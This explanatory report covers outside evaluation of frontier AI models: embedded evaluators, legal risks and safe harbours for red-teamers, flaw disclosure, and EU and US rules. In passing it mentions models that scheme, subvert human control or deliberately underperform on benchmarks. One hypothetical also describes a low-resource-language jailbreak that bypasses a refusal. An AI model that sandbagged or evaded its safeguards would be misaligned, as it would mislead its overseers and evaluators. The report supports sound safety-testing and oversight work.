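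Goodfire fits the Frontier Model Forum's first condition least well. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its work and will use it to make training safer, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but a recent acquisition target has more to consider than an ordinary evaluator when it decides how to word a criticism. Goodfire's help may well make OpenAI's models safer, but in the Forum's terms it is mostly supplementation, lending the developer expertise, and doesn't serve as a check on OpenAI's conclusions.

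Apollo Research has a milder version of the problem. It has already worked with OpenAI to test training methods that OpenAI designed to prevent scheming, and to study how models behave when they know someone is watching. Now it will judge whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. The earlier work is a large part of why Apollo is qualified to do this, but it also gives Apollo some stake in the methods it helped study.

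OpenAI technically meets the second condition by admitting four organisations, but it has given them largely different questions. This lets them examine more issues, but if Transluce's review of the alignment tests is too generous, the other three may not notice. Apollo and METR have the most similar questions, since both are looking for misaligned behaviour that arises in training. If OpenAI let them study some of the same records and publish any disagreement, readers could judge much better how much the conclusions depend on the evaluator.

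These arrangements do less to protect evaluators from retaliation than to meet any of the other conditions. Transluce accepts no fee, so OpenAI can't cut its pay. But Transluce hopes for the larger assessment in 2027, which OpenAI could quietly drop after a harsh report, and its announcement mentions no guarantee against this. If OpenAI intends to continue anyway, it would give up little by promising to go ahead whatever the pilot finds.

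### Access and evidence

Even complete access would not be enough. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, has pointed out that access is not evidence. This is easy to forget when a company announces that outside evaluators are working on site, because the announcement is reassuring. Their presence shows only that the company let them in. They still have to find the relevant records, choose a test that could have come out badly for the company, and explain the result well enough for others to judge it.

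Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so she has an interest in how companies choose them, but her point about repeatability is good. Embedded work is unusually hard to repeat because other researchers can't obtain the internal model, training records or monitoring logs, and by the time they could, the company may have replaced all three. A second embedded team could repeat the most important tests while the material still exists.

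Expert evaluators can also get it wrong. The UK AISI's sandbagging experiment showed that a team can examine a model's internal activity and still misjudge it. METR had the same difficulty with a different question in its work at Anthropic. Its evaluators knew almost as much as Anthropic's own researchers, but METR says that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence meant.

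This difficulty worries Cotra, who thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI even a few months ahead. Embedding evaluators partly conflicts with her remedy of publishing the evidence, because companies open their records on the understanding that most of the contents will stay private. A few evaluators may become very well informed while everyone else has to trust their judgement. Companies could ease this conflict by releasing redacted evidence later, once it no longer helps competitors. Training details lose much of their commercial value within a year or two, and researchers could then check whether the embedded evaluators had interpreted them correctly.

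## What protects researchers who test without an invitation?

The main protection for researchers who test without an invitation is the safe harbours that some developers promise. Embedded evaluators can negotiate protection from retaliation before they start, but uninvited researchers have only the terms that every customer accepts, which usually forbid the test. US officials have reduced some of the legal risk since 2022, but their decisions don't stop a company from closing a researcher's account, which is the most likely penalty.

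### Terms of service and account bans

A developer's terms of service bind customers to its usage policy, which lists what they may not do with a model. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that these policies usually prohibit many requests that are legal. A researcher who asks a chatbot for racist abuse to test its filter breaks the same rule as someone who wants the abuse.

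A developer can respond to uninvited testing by closing the researcher's account or suing. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, but cited no lawsuit by an AI developer against a safety researcher. Their main example is their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who helped to show that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard when a company also blocks credit cards and email addresses. In its terms, Midjourney warned anyone whose deliberate copyright infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

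A ban can also end a researcher's other projects, so the threat of one affects even people whom no company has punished. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who waited for others to go first, chose milder subjects or shared findings only with close contacts. These accounts come from informal conversations among people who had decided to do the work, so they leave out anyone who gave up the idea and may understate the problem. A rough comparison comes from social media, where more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue them, according to a 2023 news report cited in the paper.

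Some researchers avoid the risk by testing open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which they can run on their own computers without an account that a company could close. But they learn little this way about the filters and monitoring that protect closed products.

### US law on computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. It allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. Whether it covers jailbreaks is unsettled. A customer has permission to send prompts, and most jailbreaks are just prompts that break a rule about content. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not when they misuse information they are allowed to reach. This reading favours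 red-teamers. But the case concerned a police officer who searched a database, and Longpre and colleagues say that applying the law to attacks on AI models is complicated.

At least one developer has described testing as hacking. In February 2024, OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, arguing in part that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to obtain its evidence. OpenAI was defending itself, so this is weak evidence that it would sue a researcher, but a cautious university lawyer would notice it.

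Criminal charges have been less likely since 2022, when the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who try to avoid harm, and who use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. It applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

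The policy is also about security flaws, and many failures of AI models are not security flaws. A researcher who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's messages has clearly found one, but the policy might not apply to a researcher who shows that the chatbot gives worse medical advice to Black patients, which may be just as serious. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, criticise the same gap in Congress's approach, which encourages bounties and legal protection for security research but not for AI safety research.

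### The Copyright Office's 2024 decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally bans people from bypassing a technical measure that restricts who can get at a copyrighted work, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The encryption on a film disc is a typical example of such a measure. AI software can also be copyrighted, so researchers worried that a developer might claim that its safeguards are access controls and that jailbreaking circumvents them.

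Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for one to cover security research on bias in generative AI. The Librarian refused in October 2024. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Copyright Office reasoned that terms of service, rather than technical locks, were holding researchers back. An exemption would not have changed those terms.

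The refusal still gave researchers some reassurance. In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Hacking Policy Council, which had pressed the Office on the issue, reads the final rule as confirming that the techniques of AI trustworthiness research don't violate section 1201. If so, people who only send prompts never needed an exemption. But a court could read the law differently, so they have less certainty than an exemption would have given them.

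The exemptions up for renewal in the current round include one for good-faith security research on computer programs, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. In October 2026 the Register of Copyrights, who advises the Librarian, announced plans to recommend renewing every exemption but one, which concerns medical devices. The security exemption should therefore last until October 2030, although a researcher studying bias or bad advice can't rely on it for protection.

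The Office has also sorted the petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, with supporters' evidence due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* does not list the classes, so it is unclear from the document whether AI research is among them. The Librarian can exempt only the act of bypassing a lock, so Section 1201's separate ban on supplying tools for that purpose would still apply under any new exemption.

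The table applies these rules to some typical acts. The entries on the two statutes are tentative, because the law on attacks against AI models is unsettled.

| What the researcher does | Terms of service | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a prompt that the usage policy forbids | Usually a breach | Unclear, but *Van Buren* favours the researcher | Probably no violation, on the Office's 2024 reasoning |
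| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually a breach | Riskier, because the company has withdrawn permission | Unclear |
| Extracts other customers' data | A breach | Riskier still, because the data were closed to the researcher | Depends on whether a technical lock protected copyrighted material |
| Publishes software that carries out an attack | Often a breach | Depends largely on how the researcher tested it | Possible violation of the ban on tools, if the software bypasses a lock |

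### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises to researchers, and more than 100 researchers supported the idea in an open letter. Both promises would cover research into any behaviour that a usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and dangerous advice as well as security flaws.

Under the **legal safe harbour**, a developer would promise not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure rules. It would waive any conflicting terms of service and make no claim under section 1201. It would also declare the research "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is probably the most valuable part because liability under the Act depends on whether access was authorised. If somebody else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known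 that the research was in good faith.

The **technical safe harbour** addresses account bans. A developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would not restrict research because it conflicts with the developer's interests. It would also offer an access programme with independent and timely review and an appeals process, and would restore any accounts it wrongly suspended.

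In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the developer had included;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users;
- stop testing if they came across private data, report it at once and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues wanted to judge researchers' good faith by what they had done, rather than leave the decision to the developer alone. Under their proposal, researchers in a legal dispute would ultimately have to show a court that they had followed the rules. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta both offered safe harbours for security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. Under such a policy, a researcher is protected only until the company decides otherwise, which it might do after an embarrassing finding.

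Courts are too slow and expensive for disputes over closed accounts, so the paper proposes two alternatives. Under the first, universities, nonprofits or government bodies would approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would receive its own access keys, choose who could use them and answer for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Developers might choose only a few friendly partners, so the paper suggests that the National AI Research Resource, a US programme that gives researchers computing and data, help select the organisations.

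The other way is to review suspensions afterwards. Researchers would register their plans in advance, and an independent reviewer would ideally hear any appeal. This leaves more power with the developer, which still makes the initial decision to suspend an account. But it needs no new network of partners, so a developer could start sooner.

### What companies have promised

Longpre and colleagues compared seven companies' policies in early 2024.

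| Company | Safe harbour | Reasons given for blocking a user | Appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | None found | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | None found | None found |
| Meta | Security research only, at its sole discretion | None found | None found |
| Cohere | No formal one, but it allowed stress tests if researchers reported harmful outputs immediately | None found | None found |
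| Google | None | Some | None found |
| Inflection | None | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | None found | Yes |

OpenAI had added model safety to its safe harbour that January, after reading a draft of the paper. This shows that a company could widen its promise quickly if it wanted to. The scope was still ambiguous, however, and OpenAI did not reply when the researchers emailed to ask how its usage policy treated research.

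In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for serious risks of abuse or harm, even when they don't count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It runs alongside the older security bounty, through which OpenAI invites "hackers acting in good faith" to report flaws. Researchers can report findings through either program, but they still need to check whether OpenAI also promises in the rules not to ban or sue them. The 2024 table doesn't show what the other six companies allow now.

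If AI companies used the same safe-harbour text, researchers could avoid interpreting a different policy for each one. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other organisations, published such a text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It covers tests of a model's behaviour, including attempts to bypass its safeguards. CyberScoop reports that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research.

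HackerOne sensibly says that a company should not decide on its own that a researcher acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practice, and the company can't withdraw protection retroactively. But the framework names no arbitrator, so a company could keep disagreeing.

Adoption is voluntary. New HackerOne programmes get the older safe harbour for security research by default but have to switch on the AI version. Once a company has done so, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off, which prevents the company from hastily withdrawing it after bad publicity. HackerOne argues that authorising research in advance may also benefit companies by helping to distinguish a test from a data breach that privacy law requires them to report.

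Adopting the framework does not change which systems a programme covers. A company could display the safe harbour badge while leaving its most capable model out of the programme, so researchers also need to read the scope. The framework provides a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to take legal action, but it doesn't require the company to keep researchers' accounts open.

### One researcher, with and without protection

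Imagine a linguist at a small university who wants to know whether chatbots are as safe in Yoruba as in English. A popular model refuses to explain how to poison a water supply when she asks in English, but answers when she asks in Yoruba. One answer might be a fluke, so she repeats the test 200 times.

**Without a safe harbour**, the company's monitoring flags a researcher's 200 questions about poison, and staff close her account. They cite the terms of service but give no details. The only way she can find to appeal is a general support form. Her translation project stops too, because it used the same account.

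She has to decide whether to report the failure. Reporting it would prove that she broke the terms, and the university's lawyer would rather she didn't name the company. She could tell a few trusted colleagues, or publish a vague paper that nobody can reproduce. She could post everything online, but that would help anyone who wants to misuse the model. If she stays quiet, the company may not learn about the problem until someone with bad intentions finds it. She can't check whether a later version is safer, because she no longer has an account.

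**With both safe harbours**, she registers before she starts. The form that Longpre and colleagues suggest would ask for her name, university, access key and fellow investigators, as well as the sensitive subjects she planned to test and when. When monitoring flags her account, staff look up the registration and check that she belongs to a recognised institution, that her questions fit the plan and that she has not broken the disclosure rules. They find no problem and leave the account open.

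Suppose a cautious employee suspends the researcher's account anyway. The company has to contact her university and explain why. She appeals, and an independent reviewer restores the account within a fixed period (the paper's example is 30 days). That is still a long time in a short project, but she can plan around it.

She promptly reports the failure and sends her prompts to the company, which has 90 days before she publishes. After 60 days it says it has fixed the problem, so she repeats her test and finds that the model now refuses in Yoruba but still answers in Hausa. She reports that too. On day 90 she publishes the Yoruba failure rates and her method, without the instructions for poisoning water. She no longer needs to hide the company's name, because it has promised not to sue her for research that follows its rules.

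The safe harbours protected her and made her finding more useful. She could report it early, check the first fix and give other researchers enough detail to reproduce the study. The company could still have ignored her, since neither promise obliges it to fix anything. Her main way to put pressure on the company would then have been the publication deadline.

### Reporting flaws that affect several developers

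Software companies and security researchers have long used similar deadlines. In 2023 the Hacking Policy Council said the same norms, including time to fix a problem before publication, should eventually apply to reports of AI misalignment. This is harder with AI models because a flaw in one developer's model may also exist in others. If the linguist finds that four companies' chatbots fail in Yoruba but tells only one company, the other three will learn of it only when she publishes.

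*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes three changes. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of engagement. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept a wide range of flaws and protect the people who report them. New shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations its AI framework follows.

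The linguist could use a standard report to record the exact model version, the language, the prompts, the number of attempts and failures, and who might be hurt. Developers need these details more than they would for an ordinary software bug, which often happens every time someone follows the same steps. A model may fail in only 12 of 200 attempts, so an engineer who tried the prompt once would probably see a refusal and dismiss the report.

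A broad programme would help because her finding involved no stolen password or entry into a closed system, so a traditional security team might reject it as outside its remit. A coordinator could then alert the other three developers, so she would not have to find the right contact at each.

Wider circulation also adds risk, because every extra recipient could leak the attack before anyone has fixed it. A coordinator could reduce this risk by first warning developers only that their models may fail on dangerous requests in Yoruba, then sending the working prompts to named staff at each company. That would take longer, but most developers could start testing from the warning alone.

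A single disclosure deadline won't suit every flaw. A company can change a filter in a day, while retraining a model may take months. Ninety days is also a long time to leave people uninformed if a chatbot is giving them dangerous medical advice. In that case, an early public warning without the technical details would protect users better than silence.

### Could misusers pose as researchers?

The main objection to safe harbours is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on conduct, which the company or a court can examine afterwards. Someone who used a model to write scam emails can't show that they reported a flaw promptly and avoided harming anyone. The legal safe harbour gives a criminal very little protection, and criminal law still applies.

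The objection is much stronger against the *technical* safe harbour. A later review can settle whether a company may sue, but it can't take back instructions for making a nerve agent once someone has them. Researchers whose accounts are protected from bans can also keep trying, so even an attack that rarely works will probably succeed eventually.

The easier the exemption is to claim, the more impostors it will cover. Suppose that monitoring flags 1,000 accounts for questions about nerve agents, and that 20 belong to genuine researchers. If one in ten of the other 980 users falsely claims to be a researcher and the developer believes everyone, it will exempt 98 impostors as well as the 20 researchers. If a university has to vouch for each person and only one impostor in 50 gets past this check, the developer will exempt about two impostors. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate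 why developers should verify claims to the exemption for the most dangerous subjects.

Institutional approval can exclude good testers. Southen was an artist, and some of the best-known jailbreakers work under pseudonyms. Longpre and colleagues would include nonprofits such as EleutherAI among the approved institutions, and these nonprofits might vouch for independent researchers more readily than a university would. Even so, a newcomer without contacts would find it harder to qualify than a professor would.

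Developers could set stricter requirements for more dangerous tests. Anyone who registers could test for bias, insults or copied images, with a review only if something goes wrong. For tests involving weapons or serious cyberattacks, a developer could require an institution's approval in advance. It could also keep its usual filters running during the tests, since promising not to ban researchers doesn't oblige it to answer every question. This would remove most of the danger while protecting a large share of useful research.

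Longpre and colleagues believe the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but say the trade-off needs more empirical study. A developer could run a trial with a few universities and publish how many accounts it flagged, how many suspensions reviewers reversed and how many approved users turned out to be malicious.

### What a company's promise can't cover

A developer can give up its right to sue, but it can't prevent a prosecution. Longpre and colleagues warn that some violations of both US statutes are crimes, including breaking section 1201 wilfully for commercial gain. Producing certain material can also be illegal, whatever the reason. The hardest case is testing whether an image generator can create sexual images of children, because a researcher who gets it to produce one may commit a serious offence. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear rules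 for such tests and, where appropriate, protect responsible testers. Guaranteeing that protection might require a statute, though a prosecution policy like the Justice Department's would help.

The promise doesn't bind other companies or individuals either. A chatbot on a shop's website may run on one company's model and another's servers, and a test could break the terms of all three. If a jailbreak exposes a customer's private messages, the customer may have a claim against the researcher. The developer can say the research was in good faith, but the researcher still has to defend the case.

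A developer's promise written with US law in mind does not settle a researcher's legal position in other countries. Longpre and colleagues based their template commitments on US statutes and say that other countries may impose substantially different requirements. A researcher in Lagos who tests an American model could still need advice on Nigerian law, even with a promise from the developer.

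## What do governments require?

Neither the EU nor the United States unconditionally requires developers to have outsiders test a frontier model before release. The EU comes closest, because its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks and, under a voluntary code, outside evaluation is a normal part of that work. In the United States, federal testing is voluntary, and state laws mostly require developers to disclose what testing they have done.

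### The EU's AI Act and its code

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models. Article 55 requires them to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The article does not specify who must do the testing.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out the EU AI Act's requirements in more detail. Developers can follow the code or show another way that they comply with the Act, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The Act's rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have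 until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the Code alone. A signatory that skips outside evaluation would still have to convince the Commission's AI Office that its own tests were enough.

### When the Code calls for outside evaluators

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code. Signatories agree to test their models for systemic risks and to have independent external evaluators test them too. The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The external testing requirement has two exceptions.

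A developer needs no outside evaluator for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks it has already fully assessed, or one on the market before the Code. The older model can be the developer's own. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the older one on simple benchmarks and must not create materially different ways of causing harm. A flagship that is better at hacking than its predecessor would fail this test for cyber risk, so the exception mostly suits minor releases. The exception relies on the developer's own benchmark runs, so a model that deliberately underperformed on them could wrongly qualify.

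The other exception is for developers that search early for a qualified evaluator and fail to appoint one. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The developer can then proceed without an evaluator, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic when evaluators are scarce, but it could also reward a company that offered such poor terms that nobody applied.

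The AI Office is supposed to catch abuses of both exceptions. Developers that use an exception must justify it in a Model Report, due to the Office by the time they release the model (or up to 15 business days later, if the Office agrees they are acting in good faith). If outsiders did test the model, the developer explains why it chose them and includes any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality agreements. The public may get only a summary of the Model Report.

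### Access and qualifications under the Code

Charnock and colleagues found the Code's term "appropriate" access too vague, and the glossary does little to clarify it, defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. Under a more concrete appendix, evaluators should get adequate access to the model, which can include its internal activity, output probabilities, visible reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about training data and past tests, enough computing power, and enough time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

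Much of that list is qualified by "as appropriate", so one developer could offer access to the model's internals and another only its text output, and both could claim to comply. The 20 days are also an example, not a requirement. SecureBio had at most 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is shorter than the example but doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the Code.

The Code is firmer on privacy, barring developers from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs to the model or its answers without the evaluators' express permission. This helps keep test questions out of training data.

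To be "adequately qualified", evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. They must also agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The Code suggests demonstrating expertise with a PhD or equivalent experience, a published and respected test method, or three years of relevant work. A self-taught jailbreaker could qualify through experience, but might find that experience harder to prove.

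An independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control. It is unclear how large a fee would count as financial dependence. At an online workshop on 15 July 2026, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission, the experts' feedback was mostly positive, but they raised some concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office published its response in October as its current view, which it may revise. This gives developers guidance on whom to hire, but there is no official list of approved evaluators.

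The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who test responsibly, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These promises amount to both kinds of safe harbour, but they only protect evaluators a developer has selected, so the uninvited linguist in the earlier example would have to apply first.

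### The Commission's own tests

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It therefore doesn't have to rely on evaluators chosen by developers. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how it would carry out these evaluations. According to *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, the Commission's evaluators could demand a model's weights, access to the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. They could also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what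 they were testing. OpenAI's embedded evaluators have much less access than this.

The draft is weaker on conflicts of interest. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it would only have to consider matters such as shared ownership, staff and contracts over the previous 12 months. Uuk points out that this omits research funding, access to computing and seats on advisory boards, and that experts would not have to declare their conflicts. By comparison, the EU's medicines agency bars people who have worked in the industry within the past three years, and its food-safety agency asks for declarations covering the past five years.

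Uuk proposes phasing those rules in because so few people are qualified. Until August 2028, experts could come straight from AI companies if they cut their current ties. Stricter limits on past work would apply after that. In both periods, experts would have to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a developer. This seems a sensible compromise, because it brings in people with inside knowledge but removes the hope of an immediate job offer.

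The draft set no minimum length for an evaluation and did not require the results to be published. The Commission was still consulting on it in April 2026, so any final version may differ.

Staffing may limit the Commission more than the wording of its powers does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100. Still, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

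### Federal testing in the United States

On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. It did not release the document, disclose the metrics or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders can't tell what the tests measure or what happens to a model that does badly.

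Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, directs national-security agencies to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

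The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as third-party assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

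Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train for the test. The case for keeping the general rules secret seems weaker, since the government could publish how long testing takes and what happens after a bad result without revealing any hacking tasks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. They promised to adopt strong internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and set up board committees to review the auditors' reports. The text leaves open whether these steps could later be turned into law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI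 development* (2026).

There is currently no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) and said the companies are "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026).

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

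- By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also be in place up to a month before the standards they are meant to check. That could be useful if they point out weaknesses in a draft, but an auditor that helps write a standard will later be partly judging its own work.

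Each company chooses its auditor and writes its own standards, so a company with weak standards could easily pass its audit. The accord calls for auditors to check whether the controls work but doesn't specify red-teaming, so an auditor might never attack a model. It also doesn't define who counts as a qualified auditor, which leaves Desai's question about who audits the auditors unanswered.

### Bills in Congress

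Three proposals in Congress would replace voluntary testing with government powers, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on timing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would require AI companies to embed government evaluators. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but, in its revised form, would not set binding federal safety standards for developers. All three would leave stronger state laws in force. Any of them would probably need President Trump's signature, and Duball reports that he opposes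 federal legislation.

### California and New York

California's main law on frontier models, SB 53, covers companies that make at least $500 million a year, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. These companies must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, report how much third-party evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. A company that used no outside evaluator can say so and still comply. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

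California legislators have tried to require more. SB 1047 would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. A 2025 amendment to SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, leaving time for the auditing industry to grow, but the final law omitted this requirement.

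In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that prepare for audits but do not appear to require developers to have them. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess whether AI models comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

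An earlier version of SB 813 was more controversial. Its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the organisations that the bill would authorise, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who often sue businesses, both opposed that version.

The 2025 version of AB 1405 shows what a registry of auditors might do. Auditors would have had to enrol and pay a fee before doing certain audits, and people could have reported auditors' misconduct to the state, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Auditors would also have had to describe their procedures in enough detail for a third party to judge them. But the auditor would have delivered its report to the company it had audited, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.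 The company could then presumably have decided who else could read it, unless another law required publication.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes much the same approach as SB 53. It requires large developers to report serious incidents and disclose how they manage severe risks, but doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor.

### The regimes compared

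The table simplifies each regime. "Developer" in the third column means that the company under test makes the choice.

| Regime | Binding or voluntary | Who picks the evaluator | Who sees the report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations | Binding | The Commission | The Commission; the March 2026 draft had no duty to publish | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; limits on sale |
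| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with the Act | Developer | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | None for breaking the Code alone |
| US testing under EO 14409 | Voluntary | Federal agencies do the testing | Federal agencies | None known |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Developer | Board committee | None |
| Proposals in Congress | Binding government powers if passed | Mostly the government | Depends on the bill | Government could block a model |
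| California SB 53 | Binding disclosure; outside testing optional | Developer | Public learns how far outsiders were involved | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Rules for verifiers and auditors; no apparent duty to use one | Developer | The audited company, under a 2025 version of AB 1405 | None apparent for going without an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding disclosure; outside testing optional | Developer | Public sees the developer's disclosures | Civil penalties |

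### Should outside testing be mandatory?

Voluntary testing is least reliable for the most worrying models, because a developer that expects a bad result can skip the test, shorten it or choose a more lenient evaluator. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. Employees' warnings can stay inside a company, but an evaluator with a legal right to enter and a duty to report to a regulator would be harder to ignore.

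A legal duty would also ease evaluators' fear of losing access, provided that it let the same evaluator return or took the choice of evaluator away from the developer. It would help careful developers too, because waiting four weeks for outside tests is much less of a disadvantage when competitors also have to wait.

Audits can also inform the public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) opens with a passage arguing that audits let people make informed choices about the world they want to live in. That holds only if people can see the results, but most of the regimes in the table send the full report to a regulator or a company.

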